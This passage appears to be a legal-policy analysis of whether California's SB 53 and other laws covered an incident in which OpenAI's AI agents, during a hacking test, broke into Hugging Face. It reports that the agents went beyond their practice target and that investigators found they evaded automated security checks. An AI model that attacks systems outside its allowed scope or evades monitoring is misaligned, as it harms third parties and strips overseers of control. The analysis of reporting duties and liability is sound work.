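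Three of SB 53's four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, such as injury, death or a catastrophe. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, and the damage was far below $1 billion. An earlier version of the bill was broader, but according to the California Assembly's analysis, an amendment limited certain categories to incidents that "actually result in harm".

The remaining category is deception. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, work through its three conditions.

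| Condition in SB 53 | Arnold and Llerena's view in July | What came out in August |
|---|---|---|
| The model deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring | Arguable, because it was unclear whether the agents had tried to hide anything | METR and Redwood Research found that the agents had evaded automated security checks |
| This happened outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" | Arguably met, because the test was about hacking and not about deception | No change |
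| It showed a materially higher catastrophic risk | The hardest to meet, given the limited damage | OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for the world |

The August findings make the case for reporting stronger than it was when Arnold and Llerena wrote. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports evidence of evasion, which is directly relevant to the first condition. The evidence isn't conclusive, since the same investigators found that the agents put less effort into avoiding humans. The third condition remains doubtful, because a company can regard an event as a serious warning without accepting that it made the death of more than 50 people materially more likely.

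The law's high threshold for harm and risk is a better explanation of why the state received no mandatory report than the one KQED gave. KQED said the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion covers only tests designed to bring out deception, and OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking.

Arnold and Llerena also object that a company has to know whether an incident involved deception and raised the risk of catastrophe before it knows whether to report it, when the purpose of a report is to find that out. They would require a basic report for events that are unexpected or reveal a security failure, even if nobody was harmed. New York's and Illinois's laws use the same definition and probably would not have covered the incident either, had they been in force.

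SB 53's rules on internal use may be more relevant to these events than its incident rules. OpenAI must publish and follow a framework that covers the risk that a model used internally gets around oversight. If its staff ignored warnings that the framework required them to act on, the state could seek a penalty even though the break-in was not reportable. The outcome would depend on what OpenAI had promised in the framework.

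Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, now considers the gap a mistake, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). In August, OpenAI asked for the law to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The company had opposed the law before it passed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

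The federal government has begun to ask for reports as well. In October, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force announced that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and put a senior defence official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing a process. Hoefer adds that three federal agencies then published voluntary practices for handling incidents during training. At the end of November, Fischer and Presta (2026) wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies still decide how, when and what to report.

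### Laws that apply whatever the exemption says

A research exemption in an AI law doesn't excuse a company from other laws, such as those on computer crime. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, told KQED that if a foreign state had deliberately done the same thing to Hugging Face, it would probably have violated the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

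A criminal case would be weak. The American offences generally require a person to have acted knowingly or intentionally, and the EU's directive on attacks against information systems also covers intentional acts. OpenAI's engineers told the models to hack a practice target and tried to keep them away from everything else. A prosecutor would have a better case against staff who knew that a model was attacking outsiders and let it continue, but nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that anyone did. Privacy law is easier to apply because the duty to protect personal data does not depend on intent. If an incident exposes Europeans' personal data, the GDPR can require the organisation that held the data to notify the authorities within 72 hours.

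Product liability law lets people claim compensation for damage from a defective product without proving that the manufacturer was careless. The EU's new Product Liability Directive explicitly covers software, but only products released after 9 December 2026, too late for the summer's incidents. It also compensates only individuals, so Hugging Face could not have used it. A manufacturer has a defence if it never put the product on the market or into service. Gori notes that a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against its will. For AI, he asks whether a company should be able to rely on saying that it did not want this to happen, or whether someone should examine what it did to prevent it.

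A company in Hugging Face's position would therefore have to rely mainly on national negligence rules and prove that the developer was careless, even though the developer holds most of the evidence. The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have helped claimants obtain such evidence, but later withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Benifei in October about the gaps this left, as debate resumed over who should pay when a system causes harm during testing.
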